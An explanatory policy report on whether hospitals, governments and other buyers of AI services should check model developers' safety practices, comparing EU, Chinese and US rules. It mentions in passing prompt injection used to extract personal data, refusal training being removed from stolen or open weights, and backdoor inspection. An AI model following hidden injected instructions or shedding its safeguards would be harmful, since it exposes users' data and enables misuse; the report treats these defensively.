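# Should buyers of cloud compute and AI model access check the developer's safety practices?

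## What buyers buy and what checking a developer means

Few organisations that use artificial intelligence train their own models. Hospitals, banks, ministries and software firms mostly pay to use other companies' models, or rent machines to run them on. A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides how to test, secure and release it. A buyer is an organisation that pays for computing power or for the use of someone else's model. Most proposals for making AI safer place duties on developers, but one would also require buyers to check, before paying, that the developer holds a safety certificate or meets a published safety standard.

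The dangers behind this proposal are more serious than faulty products. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list intimate image abuse, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other software runs. A developer's safety practices are the steps it takes against such risks, such as testing whether a model would help someone attack a network or make a weapon, guarding the model against theft, and holding back a release when the tests go badly. Customers see little of this from outside, and how much they see depends on what they have bought and from whom.

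### From the hospital to the developer

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to approve. Sunoh.ai, from the health-software company healow, is one such product. Microsoft's customer story *healow drives a nearly 50% reduction in US clinician administrative burden* (2025) names Hendry Regional Medical Center as an active user. To write the notes, healow calls OpenAI's language models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

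There are four parties. The hospital is the buyer. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". The company healow is the integrator, which builds a product on a developer's model and sells that product to others. Microsoft is the cloud provider, which rents out computing power and resells access to models, and OpenAI is the developer. Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that these roles can overlap. Microsoft also sells its own scribe, Dragon, and trains some of the models in its catalogue.

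A developer such as OpenAI knows how it trained and tested a model and who has access to it. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives this privileged knowledge as one reason to hold developers accountable. It adds that whoever deploys a model controls the setting in which it is used, which also affects what harm it does.

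Microsoft sees less, and it has evaluated fewer of the models it offers than a customer might assume. Its catalogue holds over 1,900 models. In a note on safety testing, Microsoft states that it has evaluated the models it sells directly, using its own responsible-AI standards, but has not evaluated the others, including Anthropic's. The others make up the vast majority of the catalogue. Microsoft tells customers to run their own risk evaluations in either case. A hospital that assumed Microsoft had vetted every model in its catalogue would be wrong about most of them. Evaluating a model is also different from examining the company that made it.

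The integrator can send the model test questions and measure the answers. It can also read the model card, a document in which the developer describes the model, its intended uses and its known limits. For anything else, it depends on what the developer chooses or is required to disclose. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 fact sheets that AI vendors had filled in for American local governments, and interviewed 19 people who write or use such documents. Of the 39 vendors, 22 disclosed little or nothing relevant about training data, and 21 gave no performance results. Vendors whose products run on models such as GPT-4 often told the researchers that they could not answer because the developer had not given them the information. Vendors also kept their methods private because they expected competitors to read the sheets.

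The hospital, at the end of the supply chain, sees the product, the contract and the integrator's paperwork, and may not learn the developer's name. Tandem Health's *Sub-Processors* lists the outside companies that handle personal data for another AI scribe. It gives Microsoft Azure as the source of "AI models and related processing services" but doesn't name the company that trained those models. That omission is reasonable, because the list exists for data protection and a developer that never receives patient data doesn't belong on it. But a hospital with only this document would have to ask who the developer was before it could check them.

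European law requires some information to pass from developer to integrator to deployer, though less of it at each step. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which examines software that sorts job applicants, the developer must publish a summary and give the integrator specified facts about the model, while the deployer receives the finished software with instructions for use. The developer and integrator can agree in writing to share more.

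### Machines, model access and finished products

The hospital bought a product with a model inside. It could instead have written its own note-taking software and bought model access, which means using a model that runs on the supplier's machines, usually through a programming interface (API). Or it could have rented bare computing power (compute). *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes this kind of rental as using chips in another company's data centre without taking delivery of them.

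Model access and compute are billed differently. Microsoft's catalogue overview says that it charges for model access by the token, a fragment of text going in or coming out, and for machines by the hour of processor time. A buyer of model access usually knows whose model it is using, because it picks the model by name and accepts the developer's licence terms. A buyer of a finished product may have to investigate to find out whose model it uses.

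Buyers who rent compute may still need to consider a model's developer. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable machines can run the models. A hospital that runs such a model on rented machines has to consider both the owner of the machines, whom it pays, and the developer, whom it may never deal with.

A buyer of compute could check whether the data centre is secure. The owner's staff, another tenant or an intruder might be able to read patient records passing through it, or copy a model that the buyer has loaded onto the machines. If the buyer is an AI developer, theft of its model endangers the public as well as the business, because the thief could use the model in ways the developer had blocked.

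If the owner of the machines also develops AI, a buyer could check how it behaves as a developer. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to take all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had already acquired xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes the deal as turning an idle and expensive asset into high-margin revenue for SpaceX. Inspecting the data centre's physical and network security would not have shown Anthropic how xAI tests Grok.

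It is debatable whether a tenant should care about the landlord's models. The tenant's rent helps fund whatever the landlord does, well or badly, in training them. But the tenant does not use Grok or offer it to anyone, and paying a developer is a weaker connection to its models than using them. A rule for compute buyers would have to state which of the two checks it meant, because evidence for one does not count as evidence for the other.

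### A product that works and a developer that takes care

Hospitals already check AI scribes in some detail. NHS England, which leads England's public health service, publishes *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The law firm Bird & Bird dates the current version to July 2026. NHS England tells hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, assess the risks to patient data and determine whether the product counts as a medical device. Hospitals should also ask the supplier for error rates, confirm that the scribe can handle different accents, and have staff approve its output before anyone acts on it. Pilots may last up to four months.

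All of this concerns whether the product works safely for the buyer, which we can call product fitness. Evidence on product fitness is accumulating. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports on a study at five academic medical centres in which clinicians' use of scribes was associated with 0.49 more patient visits a week.

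Developer safety is a separate matter. It concerns whether the model's developer manages the dangers that the model poses to everyone. Suppose a scribe writes excellent notes and passes every check that NHS England recommends, but the developer of its underlying model guards the weights carelessly and a thief copies them. Williams and colleagues explain that a developer may train a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, but someone who modifies the model could override that training. If the thief does this, the hospital's notes remain as accurate as before, and no pilot, however long, would have revealed the problem. Conversely, a very careful developer may supply the model for a scribe that garbles what patients with a strong regional accent tell their doctor.

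Checking a product and checking its developer overlap in places. NHS England warns that attackers can extract personal data from a language model by hiding instructions in the material it reads. A developer that trains its models to resist such attacks protects both the hospital and the public. The two checks are also easy to confuse because "safety" can refer to either. Microsoft sells customers a tool for "safety evaluations", in which one language model sends hostile requests to the customer's application and another grades the replies for violent, sexual or hateful content. These evaluations are useful for checking an application, but they don't test whether the developer would notice a break-in.

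A hospital has reason to care whether an AI product is fit for use. Its own patients are at risk, and NHS England warns that the hospital may be liable for claims that arise from the product. But if a model were stolen, most of the people harmed would have no connection to the hospital. Even a buyer that protects its own interests well therefore has little reason to ask about the developer's safety practices, and a duty to check would be meant to fill that gap.

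### Four depths of check

"Check" can mean anything from a minute on a website to weeks on a supplier's premises. Four depths are worth telling apart.

1. The buyer looks up a register. It finds out whether the supplier or model is on an official list, and relies on whoever keeps the list for everything else.
2. The buyer obtains a safety certificate, a statement by an outside body that a developer, process or model met a named standard at a given date. The buyer has to see that the certificate is genuine and current and that it covers what it is buying. The certifier has done the judging.
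3. The buyer reads the audit report, in which an outside examiner sets out what it looked at, how, and what it found. The buyer still relies on the auditor for the facts but must decide for itself whether they are good enough.
4. The buyer inspects the supplier itself, with its own staff or experts whom it hires, asking its own questions and running its own tests.

The shallowest of these checks, a look-up, already exists for scribes in England. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. It endorses no supplier and leaves all assurance to the local hospital or practice, which can open the evidence behind an entry. The registry lists companies that sell scribes, so a hospital can quickly confirm that its integrator is listed without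 learning anything about the developer of the model inside. How useful a look-up is depends on what someone verified before adding the name, and about which company.

Public buyers also rely on certificates. Kuehnert and colleagues found that American agencies treated SOC 2, an accountants' report on how a company handles data, and ISO standards as signs of a decently run supplier. The researchers found no comparable certificates for how a model behaves.

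Inspection is the hardest check to picture in the hospital's case, partly because the hospital lacks the expertise. The hospital's contract is also with healow, and both healow and Microsoft sit between it and the developer, OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't have to let the hospital inspect it and may not know the hospital exists.

### Who could oblige a buyer to check

A buyer has a legal duty to check when a statute or regulation requires it and an authority or court can act if the buyer fails to do so. Some buyers in the European Union, China and the United States already have parts of such a duty. A contractual duty binds only those who signed the contract. For example, a city's contract could require its software supplier to use only models from certified developers, and the city could sue or end the contract if the supplier didn't comply.

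Developers also use model contracts to impose duties on users. Under Microsoft's terms for Grok on Azure, customers must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI can enforce it against them even though Microsoft is the seller. Contracts can therefore already pass obligations between developer, seller and customer, but a buyer that wanted the developer to promise something in return would need the bargaining power to get it.

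A buyer can have a moral duty that no contract or law imposes. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison recalls that the gas turbines powering Colossus at first ran without air-pollution permits, and quotes the writer Andy Masley: "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". Masley was talking about what a decent tenant does, and his concern was air quality, which neither data-centre security nor AI safety covers. People can believe that a buyer ought to look into a supplier's conduct and still oppose a law requiring it, for instance because they doubt that most buyers could do it well.

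### How this differs from know-your-customer rules

Governments have already asked for the reverse check, in which sellers of compute check their buyers. Such rules are called "know your customer" rules and are best known from banking. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report them to the government (summarised by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

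A newer rule goes further and is meant to stop companies that cannot buy advanced American chips from renting the same chips in a third country. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced it on 15 November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), chip suppliers must ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres are based in China or another listed country, or have owners there. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Serving such customers requires a licence above a set amount of computing power.

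A buyer's check of a developer would protect against a careless supplier, whereas a know-your-customer check protects against a dangerous customer. A know-your-customer check covers matters of record, such as where a customer has its headquarters and who owns it, though some customers lie about them. A buyer would instead have to judge whether a developer tests its models well enough, and two competent people may disagree about that.

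Sellers can ask that harder kind of question too. Before leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, spent time with senior Anthropic staff to find out what they did to make Claude "good for humanity", and was impressed. Musk also reserved the right to take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison observed that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called the clause a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

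## Laws in the European Union and China that make users check the model behind a service

Musk chose to question Anthropic's staff, but no law in the European Union or China requires customers to do the same. Lawmakers there have given customers and resellers simpler things to check, such as a mark on a product, an entry in a database, a filing number on a website or a guarantee about personal data. Someone else, usually the supplier or a regulator, has already made the judgement behind the mark or number. How much a customer learns about the developer depends on what that judgement covered.

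### Importers and distributors check the paperwork

The EU AI Act applies its heaviest duties to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act covers sensitive uses, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, for which the article lists medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act calls the company that markets a system under its own name the "provider". If a company builds hiring software on OpenAI's model, that company (the integrator) is the provider of the system, and OpenAI is the provider of the model only.

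Foreign systems often reach European customers through importers. Under *Article 23* of the Act, an importer must verify four things before it puts a high-risk system on the market:

- The provider has carried out the conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements.
- The provider has drawn up the technical documentation.
- The system carries the CE mark and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions for use.
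- The provider has appointed an authorised representative.

A distributor, which resells the system, has less to do. Under Article 24, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it must check that the system has the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions, and that the provider and importer have met a few duties of their own, such as putting their names on the product.

If a system fails the check, the importer may not place it on the market until it complies, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.23*. A distributor that has reason to think a system doesn't comply may not supply it until someone has corrected it. The distributor judges this from information it already has, so it doesn't need to test the software. Either company can be fined for breaking these rules, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

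These papers often rest on the provider's own assessment. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus on AI, confirms this in its list of what outside assessors may be approved for. A provider of hiring software does its own assessment, signs its own declaration and applies the mark. An importer that verifies all this confirms that the provider vouches for its product. This check has some value, because a false declaration exposes the provider to penalties, and a company that lacks the paperwork probably hasn't done the required work either. But the declaration covers the hiring software, not whether the developer of the underlying model guards its weights.

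### Public bodies look for the system in a database

Organisations that buy a high-risk system for their own use, rather than to sell it as importers and distributors do, are deployers. A private deployer has no duty under the Act to inspect the CE mark or the declaration before it pays. *Article 26*, a page in the European Commission's online guide, the AI Act Service Desk, sets out the duties that begin when a deployer uses the system. The deployer must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities. Banks can meet their duty to monitor the system by following financial services law, under which EU supervisors also oversee the banks' most important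 cloud providers.

Public authorities can check beforehand whether a high-risk system is in the EU database. Article 26(8) forbids them to use one they find is missing, and they must tell the provider or distributor that it is missing. They must also register their own use by selecting the system from the database, so they should notice a missing entry without any special effort. For example, if a city's job centre wants software that ranks applicants, a clerk can look up the product in a few minutes. If it isn't there, the sale has to wait until the supplier registers.

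This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring buyers to check, and it requires only a register check, the shallowest of the four depths. The provider writes its own entry. The entry describes the hiring product, so the job centre may still have to ask whose model the product uses.

Some public buyers can't check the EU database themselves. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are registered in closed parts of it, which compliance-ai-h.pages.dev's *Article 49* restricts to the Commission and certain national authorities. A police force would presumably have to ask one of them or take the supplier's word. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water or power supply, go into national registers instead. The database covers only Annex III uses, so a public hospital would not look there for an AI medical device.

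A provider can also conclude that its system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though Annex III lists the use. It still has to register the system, in a shorter form, and document its reasons. Under the omnibus, national authorities can request that documentation, but the law gives customers no such right. The job centre could see in the database which of the Act's conditions for exemption the supplier relies on, but not its reasoning, because the omnibus removed the summary of grounds from the entry.

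### Developers owe information to those who build on their models

A company that builds hiring software on another company's model can't document the software accurately without facts about the model. The AI Act therefore requires suppliers to help the companies that build on their products.

A buyer sometimes becomes one of those companies without planning to. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. An employer could take on these duties by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider then has to cooperate with the employer. Since the omnibus, this explicitly includes sharing technical documentation, warning of known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

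A provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This is a large exception, because one sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and a company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has a strong reason to include it. The employer would then have to meet the provider's duties without the provider's help.

Integrators that set out to build a high-risk system are in a better position. Article 25(4) requires them to sign a written agreement with each supplier, specifying the information, technical access and other help they need to comply with the Act. The omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things supplied and made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes its weights therefore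 seems to owe an agreement to every company that builds a high-risk system on them, including companies that downloaded the weights without contacting the developer. How this would work in practice is unclear, though the Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms.

These agreements exist so that the integrator can meet its own duties. A maker of hiring software, for example, can use one to ask how the model treats applicants with foreign names, but Article 25 gives it no obvious basis for asking whether the developer tested the model's ability to help someone attack a network.

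Article 53 is broader, because it covers general-purpose models whether or not anyone builds a high-risk system on them. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform integrators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models have further duties under Article 55, including testing for large-scale dangers and protecting the model against theft. These duties regulate developers' safety practices directly, but the Act gives the job of checking them to the Commission, which has exclusive power to supervise the developers, rather than to buyers. Customers have no right under the Act to see the test results.

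Even the information that integrators are due may not be enough to show that their systems comply with the Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* draws on work with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, whose developers and compliance staff helped researchers turn the Act's requirements into a checklist. The paper concludes that the integrator is responsible for the finished system's compliance but can lack the technical facts to demonstrate it. Deployers then struggle to supervise the software, and job applicants bear the consequences. Smaller firms will probably do no better, because a large bank has far more expertise than most buyers.

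### Most of the AI Act's checks start in December 2027 or later

Of the duties above, only those on developers of general-purpose models apply as of December 2026. They took effect on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

The duties of importers, distributors, public bodies and other deployers were due to start on that same day in August 2026. The omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed these duties and those in Article 25 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Union explains in the recitals that the technical standards were late and that member states had not set up their authorities in time. Legal 500 warns companies not to count on another extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates instead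 of tying them to the arrival of the standards.

Systems that reach the market before those dates may escape the checks for much longer, because the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly. A provider that has sold a single unit in time can go on selling identical units with no new duties. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported two objections to this exemption in April 2026, while the omnibus was still a draft. Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the AI Act, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might remain outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, expected companies to hurry their riskiest systems to market. The final text of the omnibus kept the exemption.

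For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. In 2028, for example, a job centre could buy hiring software that first went on sale in 2026 and lawfully use it, even if the centre found that the software wasn't in the database.

### Data protection law already requires buyers to check

European buyers that send personal data to an AI service have had a duty to check the provider since May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply. Under the GDPR, a "controller" is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" is a company that handles the data on its behalf. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that provide "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data and respect people's rights. If a European hospital used an AI scribe, the hospital would be the controller, the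 scribe's maker its processor, and the cloud provider a sub-processor.

Article 28 also gives the hospital ways to check the processor. The hospital's contract must require the processor to allow audits and to supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance. The processor can't bring in a sub-processor without the hospital's authorisation. An approved certificate can count as evidence that the processor offers sufficient guarantees. A hospital that neglects the check can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, an order to stop processing, and compensation claims from patients.

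The words "sufficient guarantees" don't specify how thoroughly a buyer must check its supplier, especially when that supplier has suppliers of its own. Denmark's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, to clarify this. In Opinion 22/2024, issued in October 2024, the Board answered that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however low the risk. The controller must also verify that each one offers sufficient guarantees, but how thoroughly depends on the risk to the people whose data is involved.

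The Board lets a controller start from the information that its own processor provides, but the controller should ask for more if that information looks incomplete, inaccurate or otherwise doubtful. It doesn't have to demand a copy of every contract further down the chain, though it remains responsible for the result. A hospital, which handles health records, would have to check more thoroughly than a shop that uses AI to answer questions about opening hours.

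This check is more demanding than anything the AI Act requires of a buyer, and regulators have already worked out how to scale it. But it covers only companies that handle personal data for the buyer. A developer that never receives patient records is not a processor, so Article 28 does not require the hospital to check it.

Another of the Board's opinions, Opinion 28/2024 from December 2024, does cover the developer's conduct. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, much of it about identifiable people, and may break the law in doing so. Ireland's authority, which supervises many large technology companies, asked the Board whether such a breach would affect later uses of the model. The Board answered that this depends on whether personal data remains in the model.

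- If the model is truly anonymous, so that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation. Unlawful training then doesn't taint its later use, although the user still has to handle any new personal data lawfully.
- If personal data does remain in the model, a company that deploys someone else's model should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it unlawfully. It should consider where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach. The greater the risk to individuals, the more detailed the assessment should be.

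A provider's declaration of conformity under the AI Act includes a statement that the system complies with data protection law. The Board said that a buyer can take this self-declaration into account, but that it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. If a buyer skips the assessment, an authority could find the buyer's own use of the model unlawful.

This rule comes closer than the other European rules here to making an ordinary private buyer look into how a developer behaved. But it concerns the collection of personal data, so a developer could pass even if its model were easy to steal. Most buyers would also probably struggle to carry out the assessment well. Kuehnert and colleagues found that many vendors disclosed little or nothing about training data. The public summaries that Article 53 now requires should help, and a buyer can at least search for rulings against the developer. The Board's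 opinions are guidance on how authorities should read the GDPR, and the law may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation after the omnibus took effect.

### China keeps a list of models

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, does the checking first and gives users a number to look up. Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise society must file or register with the regulator. A service with its own model must complete a national filing, while an application that directly calls a model already on file needs only to register with the local branch.

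China's registry listed 748 filed services and 435 registered applications by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Well over half of each total dated from 2025. The filed services include DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot.

In China, an application must display its model's name and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product details page, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). A customer of a registered application can therefore read the model's name on the screen and look for it on the regulator's published list. Buyers elsewhere, such as customers of an English scribe company, may never learn whose model is in the product.

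Builders of applications have a practical reason to check the list, since the lighter local procedure is for applications that call a filed model. Officials went further for government buyers in October 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration and China's main planning agency issued guidelines on AI in government. According to the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models in the Government Sector* (2026), departments should adopt only filed, market-tested models for general tasks such as answering the public's questions and drafting documents. For specialised work, such as law enforcement, they may have a model trained on their own data and expertise.

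Besides looking up a number, a department that follows the guidelines should test the model's algorithms, output and vulnerability to attack before launch, and fix any problems it finds. Few county offices could do that well, but under the guidelines they mostly don't have to. Provinces may run models centrally for the offices below them, and counties should in principle use what the higher level provides instead of deploying their own, so one capable office can check on behalf of many.

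The guidelines are weaker than a statute. They describe themselves as a work orientation and basic reference, and they set no penalty for a department that picks an unfiled model. CSET's editor notes that the guidelines don't explain how to choose among models. Hundreds of models are on the list, so requiring a filed one narrows the choice very little.

### The ban on unregistered models is missing from the 2025 standard

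Private companies in China once faced a more direct rule. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a technical document on generative AI. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* explains that the document barred companies from using unregistered third-party foundation models to serve the general public, though it let them use such models for research. The document had no legal force, but companies tended to follow it because regulators used it as a guide when assessing services.

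Safety may not have been the only motive. Geopolitechs pointed out that many Chinese start-ups were building on Llama 2, an openly published model from the American company Meta, and suggested the ban might be a signal that the government wanted them to use Chinese models.

A national standard based on that document, GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025 without the ban. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates the whole text, and no such rule appears in the requirements for models and safety measures in sections 5 and 6 or in the annexes. Under the remaining disclosure rules, a service must give users summary information about its models and should publicly state which foundation model it uses, but assessors treat the public statement as optional.

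Application developers still face pressure to use a filed model, even though the ban has disappeared. An application built on an unfiled model doesn't fit the description of applications that can use local registration, and under the government guidelines, foundation models should still come from "lawful sources". It is unclear whether officials still apply the 2024 ban when they review filings.

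The standard does include a strict duty to check suppliers of training data. A company that buys data must obtain and review the seller's commitments about its source, quality and safety, along with supporting material. If the seller can't provide them, the company may not use the data. Assessors then sample at least a tenth of the purchase records to check compliance. The drafters evidently thought a buyer could examine a supplier's evidence and reject the product, but they didn't apply the same procedure to companies that buy access to a finished model.

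### What a filed model has passed

The standard's stated purposes include supporting the filing process, so it gives a good idea of what a filing number means. Its tests are mostly about content. An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medical information. The first group includes inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism and pornography.

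To test a model, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more that covers all 31 risks. People judge the answers in one round and software in another. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

In a separate test of refusals, the model must decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so developers can't pass by making a model refuse everything sensitive.

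Similarly, developers may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". Developers had a say in these thresholds, since Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

Some requirements do concern how carefully a developer works, and a buyer concerned about safety would want the developer to meet all of them. The developer must audit its code for security flaws, inspect its models for hidden backdoors, and separate the training environment from the one that serves customers, either on different machines or by software controls on shared ones. It also needs a procedure for reassessing safety after important updates.

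But the standard has no test of dangerous capabilities. Nobody has to measure whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and no such result would block a release. The refusal test may catch some weapons questions, because a model must decline obviously extreme requests. This protection is limited when a developer publishes a model's weights, as DeepSeek does, because others can then train the refusals away. CSET's editor doubts that officials can enforce even the standard's stricter existing measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

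## United States rules for government, bank and hospital buyers

US federal agencies share a list of cloud services that have passed a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), but the country has no public register of filed models like China's. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, runs FedRAMP. In October 2026, GSA also began adding a clause about AI suppliers to its contracts. FedRAMP and this clause come closer than any other federal rule to making a government buyer or its contractor look at who is behind an AI product.

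### Agencies reuse each other's security reviews

FedRAMP dates from 2011. In its traditional procedure, a company that wants to sell a cloud service documents how it meets a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls cover things like who can log in, how the company encrypts data and how quickly it repairs flaws. The more damage a breach would do, the more controls apply. An accredited outside assessor, whom the seller pays, tests the controls and writes a report. An official at an agency that wants the service reads the report and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

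A second agency can read the same file and, under a 2022 law, must presume the assessment is adequate unless it can show a need for further assessment. It still signs its own authorisation. The first agency has to read an audit report closely, but later ones can treat the result much like a certificate.

FedRAMP's existing approval procedure was too slow for AI companies. In August 2025, GSA added Anthropic, Google and OpenAI products to its main purchasing schedule. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, AI companies awaiting FedRAMP approval were reaching agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Also in August, FedRAMP began prioritizing chatbots for general office work under a newer procedure called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and doesn't require a sponsoring agency.

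A FedRAMP assessment covers the security of the service that the agency uses. If a developer's model runs on Microsoft's approved cloud, the assessor has examined Microsoft's controls but may not have examined the computers on which the developer trained the model. FedRAMP can make the model's weights harder to steal from an approved service, but it doesn't test whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

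### The March draft made contractors answer for everyone behind the product

Agencies get most of their AI through contractors. Suppose a software firm sells the Interior Department a tool for searching documents, and the tool calls an OpenAI model through Azure. The department has a contract with the firm but not with OpenAI.

On 6 March 2026, GSA published its first proposal, a draft clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause made the contractor responsible for each service provider's compliance with it. It defined a "service provider" as anyone outside the contract who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". In the example, the firm would have been responsible for both Microsoft's and OpenAI's compliance.

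The draft also required the contractor to disclose, within 30 days of winning the contract, every AI system it used, and to give 30 days' notice before adding a service provider. It banned foreign AI systems, including any component that a non-American entity had developed. That would have excluded a great deal of open-source software and published research.

Industry objected strongly enough that GSA extended the comment period and then rewrote the clause.

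### Four roles in June, and the objections to them

The 17 June version covered only large language models. It replaced the single service provider with four roles: developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that each role had its own flow-down clause, a set of terms that the contractor must pass on to its suppliers. A company with two roles would receive two sets of terms.

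The contractor also had to exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing companies in all four roles, and to report any known breach within 72 hours. The contractor could show compliance by passing on the terms or by collecting attestations, in which suppliers state that they have met the requirements. Agencies have also used attestations for software security. Letson and colleagues warned that attestation depends heavily on whether the suppliers' statements are accurate and complete.

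The ban on foreign AI became a duty to "maximize" the use of systems under American control. Foreign open-source components were acceptable if they created no security risk.

Contractors' main complaint was that they had no power over developers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to the government. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), it argued that most contractors integrate or merely use someone else's model, so they can't see its architecture, training data or internal processing. For example, the draft clause required contractors to report whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign laws, which developers typically don't tell their customers. The coalition also argued that contractors can't force a developer to change its standard terms, and it asked GSA to excuse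 them when a developer refused to cooperate.

This is a serious objection to imposing a duty on any buyer, because the contractor is better placed than most, with technical staff and a federal contract to offer as an inducement. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, added that some AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract. But a rule that excuses every refusal gives developers little reason to cooperate. If all federal contractors had to ask the same question, a developer that wanted federal business might start answering it.

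Openly published models raised a separate difficulty because there may be no supplier to sign a contract. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, said it was unworkable to pass contract requirements down to developers of open-weight models. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), written for small software firms, pointed out that a company building on published weights can't audit how someone else selected the training data. ACT asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that host no services. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed a broader principle, which GSA largely adopted: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

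### The final clause follows government data

GSA issued the final text on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's purchasing rules that the agency can apply before formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it applies to new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment.

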